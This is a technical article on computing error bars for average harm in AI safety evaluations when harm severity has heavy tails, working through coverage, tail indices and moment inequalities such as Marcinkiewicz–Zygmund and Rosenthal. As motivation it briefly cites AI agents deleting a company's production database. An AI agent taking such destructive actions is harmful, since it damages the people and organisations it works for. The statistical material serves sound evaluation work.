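# Error bars on average AI harm when harm severity has heavy tails

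## Average harm, its error bar and what the error bar assumes

Evaluators usually test an AI system's safety by running it through a sample of interactions, scoring each one, and reporting the average score as an estimate of how the system behaves in general. They may also report an error bar, a range that shows how far this average could be from the true average because of which interactions happened to be sampled. The standard formula for the range uses only the average, the spread of the scores and their number, and it works well for many kinds of score. Harm is harder to handle because one interaction in which an AI agent deletes a company's database can do more damage than thousands in which it makes small mistakes, and the formula is very sensitive to such extreme scores. The question here is when an error bar on average harm contains the true average as often as its label implies.

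Zhou (2026) observes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that almost every benchmark of the safety or quality of large language models reports a mean. Error bars are much rarer. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics. That will probably change, since proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now call for confidence intervals. But most advice on how to compute them is written for scores without heavy tails. Arawjo's own software, for example, supports unbounded numbers but concentrates on pass/fail results, ratings and scores with fixed limits.

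### From scored interactions to an interval

Let H be the severity of the harm done in one interaction, a number that is zero or positive. It could be measured in dollars lost, people hurt or points on a rubric. Mean harm is the expected value of H, which the average severity would approach if evaluators could test forever. They estimate it from n interactions with the sample average H̄, the sum of the n severities divided by n.

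Mean harm is the probability that something goes wrong times the expected severity when it does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) calculate this product for violations by AI agents and subtract it from 1 to get a safety score, with error bars extending one standard error either side of the mean. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" that averaging with other qualities would obscure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, warns that the mean and standard error "can mask the severity distribution of failures", which range from results in the wrong format to deleted production databases. An average can hide these differences in severity even when it is exactly right. A separate problem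 is that the average may be further from the truth than its error bar shows.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard statistics for AI evaluations. Miller's starting point is to suppose that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on question i then splits into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

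Here xᵢ is the model's average score on question i over many tries, and εᵢ is the random deviation of a single try from that average. For a harm score, xᵢ is high if the request reliably leads the agent to cause harm. A request that almost always goes well but occasionally goes terribly has a low xᵢ and a highly variable εᵢ. The variance of the overall average is the variance of x plus the average variance of ε, all divided by n. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the ε term by K and leaves the x term unchanged. In Miller's example, with pass/fail scores and evenly spread question difficulty, a second try at each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of retries can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new questions reduces both terms because it increases n.

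The super-population also determines which quantity the error bar describes. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula below gives valid intervals for the generalized quantity and needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. Mean harm is a generalized quantity, because the harm an agent did in 1,000 test conversations matters mainly as a guide to future conversations, though no formula can make the test conversations resemble the future ones.

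The formula has three steps:

S² = Σ(Hᵢ − H̄)² / (n − 1)

SE = S / √n

95% interval = H̄ ± 1.96 × SE

The first line is the sample variance, the typical squared distance of a score from the average. The second converts it to the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary from one evaluation to the next. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The resulting range is the variance-based error bar.

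Suppose evaluators score 1,000 interactions with a customer-service agent. Of these, 950 cause no harm, 40 cause harm of severity 1, nine cause harm of severity 10, and one causes harm of severity 100. The severities add up to 230, so the average is 0.23, which is also the 5% failure rate times the average severity of 4.6 per failure. The squared distances from the average add up to about 10,887, so S is about 3.30 and the standard error is about 0.104. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.43.

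In this example, the worst interaction accounts for 43% of the total harm and 91% of the sum of squares. Evaluators compute an error bar from squares but use it to describe the uncertainty in a sum. The next section covers the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, which relates the two.

For pass/fail scores, Miller gives a shortcut for the standard error, √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the share of passes. A fictional model that gets 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, for an interval of roughly 64% to 67%. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also applied the shortcut to fractional scores, where it tends to make the bars too wide. With severities above 1, the shortcut can instead make them far too narrow. In the customer-service example it gives 0.013, about an eighth of the correct standard error.

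Miller states the condition for the general formula in passing, while arguing that evaluators rarely need bootstrapping (recomputing the average on many random resamples of the same data). The central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve, applies to "any evals having scores with finite variance and a large number of questions". Pass/fail scores always meet the finite-variance requirement, because the variance of a score that is always 0 or 1 cannot exceed one quarter. For severity scores, finite variance is an assumption about how harm occurs, and it could be false.

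### Coverage

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) defines coverage as the proportion of intervals that contain the true value, and nominal coverage as the stated level, here 95%. We call an error bar valid if the two match, even if it is wide. Validity is a property of the procedure over many repetitions of the evaluation, since any one interval either contains mean harm or does not.

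Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 artificial pass/fail datasets for each accuracy at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often the interval contained the accuracy that had produced the data. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the standard formula missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, even though pass/fail scores have no extreme values. For harm, the direction of the misses also matters, because an interval that lies wholly below the true mean makes a system look safer than it is.

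### Moments and the tail index

Severity has a finite variance only if extreme harms become rare quickly enough. The moment of order p is the expected value of the absolute value of the score, raised to the power p. For severity, the first moment is mean harm and the second is the expected square of severity. The variance is finite exactly when the second moment is finite. Higher moments give even more weight to the largest values.

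A heavy tail, in the sense used here, is one in which the chance of exceeding h falls like a power of h:

P(H > h) ≈ c × h^(−α) for large h

The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. (Other writers use "heavy tail" more broadly, for anything that falls off more slowly than an exponential.) Alpha determines which moments are finite. Suppose alpha is 1.5, and divide the severities into bands, each starting at twice the severity of the one before. The number of interactions then falls by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power 1.5) from each band to the next. Severity doubles, so each band adds about 71% as much to the mean as the one before, and the total converges. Squared severity quadruples, so each band adds about 41% more to the second moment than the one before, and that total grows without limit. Mean harm is therefore finite, but the variance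 is infinite.

The same sum works for a moment of any order p. A band's contribution changes by a factor of 2^(p − α) at each doubling, so the moment is finite if p is below α and infinite if p is above it. If p equals α, the bands of an exact power law all contribute the same amount, so the moment is also infinite.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, describes the same thing with a shape parameter ξ (xi). As Zhou explains, a positive ξ means a power-law tail, zero means a tail that decays exponentially, and a negative ξ means a hard upper limit. For positive ξ, alpha is 1/ξ, which *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation with contaminated data, describes as the order of the highest finite moment. This conversion doesn't work for the other two kinds of tail. Software that estimates alpha will still return a number for data with an upper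 limit, but that number doesn't separate finite moments from infinite ones.

Four values of alpha matter for the error bar.

| Tail index | Equivalent xi | What becomes finite | What the error bar gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha above 1 | below 1 | the mean | there is a mean harm to estimate |
| alpha above 2 | below 1/2 | the variance | the usual central limit theorem applies, and S² has a true value to approach |
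| alpha above 3 | below 1/3 | the third moment | the average approaches the normal distribution at the usual rate, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n |
| alpha above 4 | below 1/4 | the fourth moment | the sample variance has a finite variance of its own |

When alpha is between 2 and 4, the sample variance still converges to the true variance, but more slowly and with larger swings. When alpha is below 2, the true variance is not finite, so the sample variance has no finite value to converge to. The formula's output doesn't show either problem, because any finite list of scores has a finite S and the software prints an error bar whatever alpha is.

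A distribution can have finite moments of every order and still be extremely lopsided. One example is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. All its moments are finite because its tail eventually falls faster than any power. But if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, only 16% of interactions are above the mean, and the worst 1% account for about 37% of the harm. Its skewness, the usual measure of lopsidedness, is about 414, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution, which already looks quite lopsided on a chart. So alpha determines which theorems apply, but not how many interactions it takes before they are useful.

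### The argument for the error bar

The case for treating H̄ ± 1.96 × SE as a valid 95% interval comes down to four premises, each of which a later section tests:

1. The variance of severity exists, meaning that it is finite.
2. The sample variance is close to the true variance at the sample size the evaluators have.
3. The sample average is close to normally distributed at that sample size.
4. The interactions are independent draws from the population of interest, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another.

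If the true variance is σ², independence makes the variance of the average exactly σ²/n. If the average is also close to normally distributed, it falls within 1.96 × σ/√n of mean harm in about 95% of evaluations. Evaluators don't know σ, so they use S instead, which introduces little error as long as S² is close to σ². Miller's correction for questions that come in related groups still assumes that the groups are independent of one another.

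Bowyer and colleagues use Slutsky's theorem to justify replacing σ with S. Like the central limit theorem, it describes what happens as n grows without limit, and neither theorem gives a sample size at which the approximation becomes close. The figures in circulation come from scores with much lighter tails than harm severity, so there is no particular reason for them to apply to it. The "few hundred" datapoints in the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper come from simulated pass/fail results. Miller's suggestion that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a calculation about detecting a three-point difference between two models, with a variance of 1/9 for the difference in their scores.

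The premises are sufficient for a valid error bar, but the error bar may still be valid if one of them fails. The interval contains mean harm exactly when the t-statistic, the error of the average divided by its estimated standard error, lies between −1.96 and 1.96. One very large score raises both the average and the estimated standard error, so part of its effect can cancel in the ratio. If a premise fails, we need a further argument to determine how much coverage is lost and on which side.

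## The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, step by step

In 1937 Józef Marcinkiewicz and Antoni Zygmund proved that the error of a sum of independent scores has the same typical size, up to a constant factor, as the square root of the summed squares. Evaluators compute the standard error from almost the same square root, so the inequality might justify the error bar without relying on the bell curve.

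### The statement

Let μ be mean harm, and let Yᵢ = Hᵢ − μ be the centred score of interaction i, meaning its severity minus the true mean. The inequality compares two quantities:

T = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ

V = √(Y₁² + Y₂² + … + Yₙ²)

T is n times the error of the sample average. V is the square function, and V/n is nearly the standard error, which uses the sample average in place of μ and √(n(n − 1)) in place of n. If the true mean harm μ in the customer-service example equals the observed average of 0.23, V is the square root of 10,887, or about 104.3. Dividing V by the 1,000 interactions gives the standard error of 0.104 again.

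Both quantities vary from one evaluation to the next. To compare their typical sizes, take the moment of order p and then its p-th root, which returns it to the units of severity:

‖T‖ₚ = (E|T|^p)^(1/p)

This is the p-norm of T. A larger p gives more weight to the rare evaluations with enormous errors. In the form that Brandolini, Chen and colleagues (2013) use in *Discrepancy and numerical integration on metric measure spaces*, the inequality is that for every p of at least 1 there are positive constants A(p) and B(p) with

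A(p) × ‖V‖ₚ ≤ ‖T‖ₚ ≤ B(p) × ‖V‖ₚ

for all independent scores with mean zero. The constants depend on p alone. They are the same for ten interactions as for ten million, and the same for every distribution of severity. The scores may even have different distributions, as they do when an evaluation mixes routine requests with dangerous ones.

The inequality requires variables with mean zero, and raw harm scores don't have it. If each of n interactions does harm of 1, the raw scores add up to n, while the square root of their summed squares is only √n. The ratio grows with n, so no constant can bound it. Subtracting μ removes this growth and leaves only the fluctuations. Evaluators don't know μ, so they subtract the sample average instead. This usually makes little difference, but it makes a large one when the sample contains no severe failures. If every sampled interaction is harmless, each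 Yᵢ equals −μ and V is μ√n, but the sample variance is zero.

### At p = 2, variances add

Squaring T produces the squares Yᵢ² and the cross products YᵢYⱼ. For independent scores, the expected value of a cross product is the product of two expected values, both of which are zero. Only the squares survive:

E[T²] = E[V²] = nσ²

At p = 2, both constants are 1, and the inequality becomes the rule that the variance of a sum of independent scores is the sum of their variances. If all the scores have the same variance σ², that sum is nσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²/n. For other values of p, two inequalities replace this equality.

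The p-norms average over all possible evaluations, whereas coverage depends on how T and V compare within each one. The difference is large even at p = 2, where the averages match exactly. Suppose severe failures are so rare that nine evaluations in ten contain none. Those nine have almost no spread, so their error bars are far too narrow. The tenth has enough spread that E[T²] still equals E[V²].

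### Khintchine's inequality and the proof

The proof relies on an older result about random signs. Take fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and give each a plus or minus sign by tossing a fair coin. (Probabilists call these Rademacher signs and write them as εᵢ.) Let R = Σεᵢaᵢ. Khintchine's inequality, which goes back to a 1923 paper on binary expansions, bounds the p-norm of R above and below by constant multiples of √(Σaᵢ²).

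*A Marcinkiewicz-Zygmund inequality and the Kadec Pełczyński theorem in Orlicz spaces* (Berkes, Stefanescu and Tichy, 2025) gives a short proof, which starts by rescaling the numbers so that their squares add up to 1. The expected value of e^R is the product of the terms cosh(aᵢ). Each term is at most e^(aᵢ²), so the product is at most e. The same bound holds for the expected value of e^(−R), so the expected value of e^|R| is at most 2e. Since any power of |R| is at most a constant times e^|R|, every moment of R has a bound that does not depend on n or on the individual numbers.

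For the lower bound, the case that needs work is p between 1 and 2. Hölder's inequality gives

E[R²] ≤ (E|R|)^(2/3) × (E[R⁴])^(1/3)

The left side is 1, and E[R⁴] is at most 3, so E|R| is at least 1/√3, or 0.58. The fourth moment is too small for R's variance to come from a few huge values, so R's average size cannot be tiny. Raw harm scores are not guaranteed to have such a small fourth moment, so the proof has to introduce the signs before it can use this fact.

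The step from Khintchine's inequality to the upper bound of Marcinkiewicz and Zygmund goes as follows.

1. Imagine a second, independent evaluation with centred scores Yᵢ′ from the same distributions, and let Dᵢ = Yᵢ − Yᵢ′. Subtracting independent noise with mean zero cannot reduce the p-norm of a sum when p is at least 1, so ‖T‖ₚ ≤ ‖ΣDᵢ‖ₚ.
2. Each Dᵢ is symmetric, meaning that Dᵢ and −Dᵢ have the same distribution. Multiplying each one by a random sign therefore leaves the distribution of the sum unchanged.
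3. Hold the sizes of the Dᵢ fixed, so that only the signs are random. Khintchine's inequality now applies, and averaging over the sizes gives ‖ΣDᵢ‖ₚ ≤ B × ‖√(ΣDᵢ²)‖ₚ, where B is Khintchine's upper constant.
4. By the triangle inequality, √(ΣDᵢ²) is at most V plus V′, the square function of the imaginary evaluation. These have the same distribution, so ‖√(ΣDᵢ²)‖ₚ ≤ 2‖V‖ₚ.

Together, the steps give ‖T‖ₚ ≤ 2B × ‖V‖ₚ. The lower bound uses the same steps in reverse order. Khintchine's inequality bounds V by the randomly signed sum of the Yᵢ. Subtracting the imaginary scores turns this into the sum of the Dᵢ, which equals T − T′ and so has p-norm at most 2‖T‖ₚ.

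These steps rely mainly on independence, though Donald Burkholder later extended the inequality to martingales, in which scores may depend on earlier ones. The proof also discards the direction of the error, which matters for harm. Severity has rare large values on one side only, but Dᵢ has them equally on both sides, so after step 1 we can't tell whether the average was too high or too low. The final inequality concerns only the error's absolute size.

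### The constants

Mathematicians know the best constants in Khintchine's inequality. When p is between 1 and 2, the upper constant is 1 because a p-norm never exceeds the 2-norm in that range, and when p is above 2, the lower constant is 1 for the same reason. The other constants took much longer to find. At p = 1, take two numbers, both equal to 1. Their randomly signed sum has absolute value 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1, while the square root of the summed squares is √2. The lower constant is therefore at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Szarek and Ball made simple* (2026) describes Littlewood's 1930 work on bilinear forms, in which he conjectured that no other choice of numbers gives a smaller ratio. Szarek proved this. Haagerup then gave a different proof and found the best constants for p above 1, according to Xie (2026), *Stability of Szarek's inequality with best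 constant*.

For p above 2, the best upper constant is the p-norm of a standard normal variable. At p = 4 this is the fourth root of 3, or about 1.32. By the central limit theorem, sums of many equal numbers approach this constant, but *Fourth-Moment Geometry of Rademacher Sums* (2026) notes that no finite sum attains it. For example, with N equal numbers whose squares add up to 1, the fourth moment is 3 − 2/N.

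If the scores are already symmetric, the proof can skip steps 1 and 4, and the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund constants equal Khintchine's. *Optimal constants in the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequalities* (Ferger, 2014) covers this case. Harm scores are far from symmetric, and for them the proof loses a factor of up to two in each direction. Brandolini and colleagues give the ranges: A(p) is between half of Khintchine's lower constant and that constant, and B(p) is between Khintchine's upper constant and twice that constant. The upper constant grows like √p, as the p-norm of a normal variable does (Ren and Liang, 2001, *On the best constant in Marcinkiewicz-Zygmund inequality*).

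### The case p = 4

We can calculate both sides exactly at p = 4, and the result shows how many interactions an evaluation needs. Suppose the scores are independent and identically distributed, with variance s2 and fourth moment m4 = E[Y⁴].

T⁴ is the sum of all products YᵢYⱼYₖYₗ. As Brandolini and colleagues point out for even powers in general, a product has expected value zero if any index occurs in it only once, because that score is independent of the rest and has mean zero. Two kinds of product survive. There are n in which all four indices are the same, each worth m4, and 3n(n − 1) in which the indices form two different pairs, each worth s2². The factor of 3 is the number of ways to split four positions into two pairs. In V⁴ the scores arrive already squared, so only one of the three pairings occurs:

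E[T⁴] = n·m4 + 3n(n − 1)·s2²

E[V⁴] = n·m4 + n(n − 1)·s2²

Let κ = m4/s2², which is the kurtosis of a single score. Dividing one line by the other gives

E[T⁴] / E[V⁴] = (κ + 3(n − 1)) / (κ + n − 1)

This ratio is always between 1 and 3. If n is much larger than κ, the pairs dominate, V is nearly constant across evaluations, and the ratio is close to 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. If n is much smaller than κ, the ratio is close to 1, because the fourth moments of T and V both come from evaluations in which a single score is so large that T and V nearly equal it.

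Suppose an interaction does harm L with a small probability q, and otherwise does none. The variance is about qL² and the fourth moment about qL⁴, so κ is about qL⁴/(qL²)², or 1/q. The size of the harm cancels out. Comparing n with κ is therefore the same as comparing nq, the expected number of severe failures in the sample, with 1. The table shows the exact values when q is one in a thousand.

| Interactions | Severe failures expected | E[T⁴] / E[V⁴] | Standard deviation of V², as a share of its mean |
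|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 316% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.82 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2.98 | 10% |

The last column, √((κ − 1)/n), shows how unstable the estimated variance is, which matters because the error bar's second premise is that the sample variance is close to the true one. Even at 1,000 interactions, the summed squares typically differ from their expected value by as much as that value itself.

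Including minor failures helps little. If we treat the customer-service sample as the true distribution, harm of 100 has a probability of one in a thousand and the smaller harms keep their observed frequencies. The kurtosis is then about 837, below 1,000 because the worst failures contribute 91% of the variance instead of all of it. In general, κ is roughly the square of that share, divided by q. With 1,000 interactions, the ratio is 2.09 and the standard deviation of V² is still 91% of its mean.

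A ratio near 3 is not enough to make the error bar valid, because it doesn't reflect skewness. The third moment, which measures lopsidedness, drops out of the calculation along with products such as Yᵢ³Yⱼ. For rare failures, the skewness of the average is about 1/√(nq), or 0.32 when evaluators expect ten severe failures and 0.10 when they expect a hundred. The excess kurtosis is about 1/(nq), so it shrinks much faster.

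The exact calculation also shows how loose the general constants are. In fourth powers, the upper constant at p = 4 is 3, even for asymmetric scores and scores with different distributions, since the same products vanish. The factor of two in the proof gives 48 instead. In *Moment inequalities for functions of independent random variables*, Boucheron, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) derive explicit constants for every p ≥ 2. Their constant at p = 4 is about 1,790, and they say that their constants are not optimal.

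Textbook users often replace V with individual moments too, which turns the bound at p = 4 into E[T⁴] ≤ C × n² × m4. Here C = 3 is enough. *Group testing schemes from codes and designs* (2015) uses a general formula that gives 5,184, while the version in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (2026) gives 9. An interval based on the fourth root of the bound would be more than six times as wide with 5,184 as with 3. The general inequality is much more useful for finding out which features of severity matter than for calculating an error bar.

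### Rosenthal's inequality

The calculation at p = 4 split the error into a part that depends on the variance and a part that comes from single large scores. Rosenthal's inequality of 1970 makes the same split for every p above 2. It replaces the random quantity V by two fixed numbers, and ‖T‖ₚ is within a constant factor of the larger one:

variance term: (Σ E[Yᵢ²])^(1/2)

largest-score term: (Σ E|Yᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

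The second term gets its name because the p-norm of the largest |Yᵢ| never exceeds it. For scores with the same distribution, *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* uses the largest score directly, bounding the p-norm of the average's error, up to constants, by σ/√n plus 1/n times the p-norm of the largest |Yᵢ|.

*Sharp Rosenthal-type inequalities for mixtures and log-concave variables* (Chasapis, Eskenazis and Tkocz, 2022) proves the lower bound for symmetric scores in two lines. Because p > 2, ‖T‖ₚ is at least ‖T‖₂, which is the variance term. Attaching random signs to the scores and holding their sizes fixed gives E|T|^p ≥ E[V^p], and V^p is at least Σ|Yᵢ|^p. The upper bound is harder. Boucheron and colleagues prove it by treating the sum of squares as another sum of independent, nonnegative numbers. This sum can rise far above its expected value only if some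 individual score is very large.

If a severe failure causes harm L and occurs with small probability q, the variance term is about L × (nq)^(1/2) and the largest-score term is about L × (nq)^(1/p). The largest-score term is bigger until nq, the expected number of severe failures, reaches 1, and the variance term is bigger above that. This crossover is the same for every p above 2, so the conclusion from the p = 4 calculation doesn't depend on choosing the fourth power. At p = 4, the largest-score term is still 56% of the variance term with ten expected failures and 32% with a hundred.

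The worst case for Rosenthal's inequality is similar. Chasapis and colleagues report the exact constant for symmetric scores. For p of 4 or more, the scores that approach this constant are almost always zero and otherwise plus or minus a fixed amount. The number of nonzero scores in the sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Apart from the symmetric signs, this is an evaluation in which the expected number of severe failures is one.

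At p = 4 the exact constant is √2. It grows like p/log p, faster than the √p of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, because two fixed numbers have to replace a quantity that can itself be unusually large. *On the error bound in the normal approximation for Jack measures* (2019) gives an explicit bound of 3.5p/log p, or about 10 at p = 4, for scores that need not be symmetric.

*Universality laws for random matrices via exchangeable counterparts* (2026) describes Rosenthal's inequality for centred scores as the moment version of Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large error when scores have a maximum. Both inequalities combine a variance with the size of the largest score.

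Rosenthal's inequality treats errors in either direction alike, but because harm is never negative, the two directions can also be bounded separately, as Boucheron and colleagues do for sums of nonnegative variables. Their bound on how far total harm can exceed its expected value includes the largest score. Their bound on the shortfall does not include it, and limits the p-norm of the shortfall to at most √(0.935 × p × n × E[H²]). The second moment therefore limits how badly a sample can underestimate harm. This is little reassurance in practice, because evaluators estimate the second moment from the same sample, and a sample that underestimates harm because severe failures are missing also underestimates E[H²].

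### When a moment is infinite

When the scores have an infinite p-th moment, both sides of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality are infinite, so it still holds but gives no useful bound.

V and T each have a finite moment of order p exactly when every score does. This holds for V because V is at least as large as any single |Yᵢ| and no larger than their sum. If every score has a finite moment of order p, so does T. Conversely, averaging T over all the scores except Yᵢ leaves just Yᵢ, and averaging cannot increase a p-norm when p is at least 1, so a finite ‖T‖ₚ implies a finite ‖Yᵢ‖ₚ. Berkes and colleagues begin their proof with this observation. In *Best possible bounds of the von Bahr–Esseen type*, Pinelis (2010) makes the same point about a related bound, whose two sides are "either both finite or both infinite".

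Suppose the tail index is 1.5. Both sides of the inequality are then infinite for every p from 1.5 upwards, including p = 2, so the p = 2 case can't show whether the error bar is valid. At p = 1.4, both sides are finite, and the inequality is as informative as it is for thin-tailed scores. Coverage depends on the ratio of T to V, roughly the t-statistic, which can behave well even when neither T nor V has a finite variance.

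### A bound for p between 1 and 2

For p between 1 and 2, a simple step turns the inequality into a bound that does not involve the variance at all. Raising a sum of positive numbers to a power of at most 1 gives no more than raising each number to that power and then adding. (The square root of 9 + 16 is 5, while the separate roots add up to 7.) Since p/2 is at most 1,

V^p = (ΣYᵢ²)^(p/2) ≤ Σ|Yᵢ|^p

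Putting this into the upper half of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, and dividing by n^p to pass from the sum to the average, gives

E|H̄ − μ|^p ≤ C × E|Y|^p / n^(p − 1)

for scores with the same distribution, where C depends only on p. The right side is finite for any p below the tail index. If mean harm exists and the tail index is above 1, there is always such a p, and the bound guarantees that the average approaches mean harm as n grows, though more slowly than the usual 1/√n.

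Bengt von Bahr and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved a bound of this kind directly, with C = 2 − 1/n. Pinelis compares several constants, which differ much less than at p = 4. For p = 3/2, the derivation above gives 2.83, von Bahr and Esseen's constant is just under 2 in large samples, a later argument gives 1.41, and Pinelis's own constant is 1.31. For symmetric scores, step 3 of the proof gives C = 1, because Khintchine's upper constant is 1 in this range. Von Bahr and Esseen obtained the same value from an inequality of Clarkson's about pairs of numbers.

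Pinelis also finds that the bound is nearly exact when two scores are highly skewed in the same direction, one of them is much smaller than the other, and the rest are practically zero. Pinelis therefore concludes that the bound should be most useful when scores are highly skewed, heavy-tailed or very different from one another, all of which could easily be true of harm. For scores with a common distribution and a finite variance, the bound is a poor choice in large samples, because ‖T‖ₚ is then at most ‖T‖₂ = σ√n, and the variance-free bound grows faster than that.

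A larger p makes the bound shrink faster as n grows, but the moment in the numerator grows without limit as p approaches the tail index. If severity follows an exact power law above a minimum of 1, with a tail index of 1.5, the moment of order p is 1.5/(1.5 − p), which is 6 at p = 1.25, 15 at p = 1.4 and 150 at p = 1.49. Evaluators also have to supply this moment themselves, because a sample cannot establish an upper limit for it. Harms too rare to have appeared in the sample could contribute any amount.

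## When the variance is infinite

The error bar's first assumption, a finite variance, fails when the tail index is between 1 and 2. The sample average still converges to mean harm, but slowly, and the sample variance keeps growing as evaluators add data. The error bar can still offer some protection because very large scores also widen it. How much depends on whether extreme scores occur on both sides of the mean or, as with harm, on only one side.

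### How fast the average converges

Marcinkiewicz and Zygmund also proved a law of large numbers that gives the rate of convergence. In the form given in *Marcinkiewicz-Zygmund Strong Law of Large Numbers for Pairwise i.i.d. Random Variables* (Korchevsky, 2014), severity has a finite moment of order p, for 1 ≤ p < 2, exactly when T/n^(1/p) tends to zero. The error of the average, T/n, then shrinks faster than n^(−(1 − 1/p)). The previous section's bound for p between 1 and 2 has the same power of n, but this theorem also shows that the average does not converge that fast if the moment is infinite. Korchevsky shows that the scores need only be independent in pairs.

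When the tail index is α, the theorem applies to every p below α and to no p above it. The error therefore shrinks essentially like n^(−(1 − 1/α)), so halving it takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data. That factor is 8 at α = 1.5, 64 at α = 1.2 and 2,048 at α = 1.1, compared with 4 when the variance is finite.

### A Pareto example

The Pareto distribution is an exact power law above a minimum value. With a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, P(H > h) = h^(−1.5) for h ≥ 1. Mean harm is 3, and half of all interactions have severity below 1.6.

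In a sample of n interactions, one on average exceeds n^(2/3), so this is the typical size of the largest draw. It is 464 for 10,000 interactions and 10,000 for a million. If we count only severities up to a cap M, the second moment is

E[H²; H ≤ M] = 3(√M − 1)

This comes to about 62 at the first cap and 297 at the second. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a typical sample variance of about 53 with 10,000 interactions and 288 with a million. The sample variance grows about fivefold and would keep growing with more data, whereas if the true variance were finite, it would be roughly the same at both sample sizes.

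About 3% of evaluations with 10,000 interactions contain a harm of at least 4,642, ten times the typical largest draw. One such harm adds more than 2,100 to the sample variance.

But the standard error still shrinks at about the right rate, even though there is no finite true variance for the sample variance to estimate. When the sample grows 100-fold, the standard error falls from about 0.073 to 0.017, a factor of 4.3, while the real error falls by a factor of about 4.6 (100 to the power 1/3). With a finite variance, both would have fallen by a factor of 10. The standard error falls more slowly here because the sample variance grows with the sample size.

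Harms more severe than the typical largest in n interactions contribute a share n^(−(α − 1)/α) of mean harm. With 10,000 interactions, that share is about 5% at α = 1.5 and 43% at α = 1.1, yet many evaluations contain no harm this severe. At α = 1.1, reducing the share to 5% would take about 200 trillion interactions.

### One huge score cannot cause a miss

Coverage depends on the t-statistic, which is a function of the ratio of T to the square function V:

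t = (T/V) / √((n − (T/V)²)/(n − 1))

Statisticians call T/V a self-normalized sum because its scale, V, is computed from the scores themselves. *Self-normalized limit theorems* (Shao and Wang, 2013), a survey, gives the exact conversion between T/V and t. For 1,000 interactions, t is between −1.96 and 1.96 when T/V is between −1.957 and 1.957, so T/V effectively determines whether the interval contains mean harm.

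When one score L is so large that the others hardly matter, T and V are both close to L, so their ratio is close to 1. In the Pareto example, adding a harm of one million to 10,000 ordinary interactions raises the average from about 3 to about 103 and the standard error to about 100. The interval then runs from roughly −93 to 299, which is too wide to be useful as an estimate but still contains 3.

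The t-statistic resists outliers in the sense that k equally enormous harms raise it only to about √k. It takes at least four such harms to push the whole interval above the true mean harm, and four are barely enough.

### When the t-statistic approaches the normal distribution

In 1973 Logan, Mallows, Rice and Shepp conjectured that T/V approaches the normal distribution if, and perhaps only if, severity is in the "domain of attraction of the normal law". A distribution is in this domain if its sums approach a bell curve after we centre them and divide by some fixed sequence of constants, which need not be σ√n. The "if" half follows from older results. Giné, Götze and Mason proved the "only if" half in *When Is the Student t-Statistic Asymptotically Standard Normal?* (1997). They also showed that if the t-statistic measured from some constant has a standard normal limit, that constant must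 be the mean.

The condition holds exactly when the capped second moment is "slowly varying", which means that doubling the cap M makes almost no proportional difference once M is large. Every distribution with a finite variance meets the condition. So does an exact power law with α = 2, even though its variance is infinite. With a minimum of 1, its capped second moment is 2 log M (natural logarithm), so each doubling of M adds 1.39 to an ever larger total. At α = 1.5, each doubling multiplies the capped second moment by about 1.41 however large M is, so the condition fails. It fails for every power law with α below 2, including α = 1.9.

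In the borderline case, Csörgő, Szyszkowicz and Wang (2007), in *On weighted approximations in D[0,1] with applications to self-normalized partial sum processes*, use the fact that V divided by a fixed sequence of constants converges to 1. V therefore still grows predictably, though not in proportion to √n. This helps only a little in practice. Shao and Wang report a result by Hall and Wang that gives the exact rate at which T/V approaches the normal distribution. For a power law with α = 2, it implies that the error in the normal approximation is proportional to 1/log n, so going from a thousand interactions to a million only about halves the error.

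The proof by Giné and colleagues uses the same kind of calculation as the p = 4 case of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality. Let Q be the sum of the fourth powers of the centred scores divided by V⁴. Q is near 1 if one score dominates and near 0 if none does. Expanding the fourth power of T/V gives

E[(T/V)⁴] = 3 − 2E[Q] + terms that are zero for symmetric scores

If T/V approaches a standard normal variable, the left side must approach 3. Giné and colleagues prove that the extra terms then vanish even for asymmetric scores, so E[Q] must approach zero. This means no single score can keep a fixed share of V². By an earlier theorem of O'Brien's, that happens only when the distribution of scores is in the domain of attraction of the normal law.

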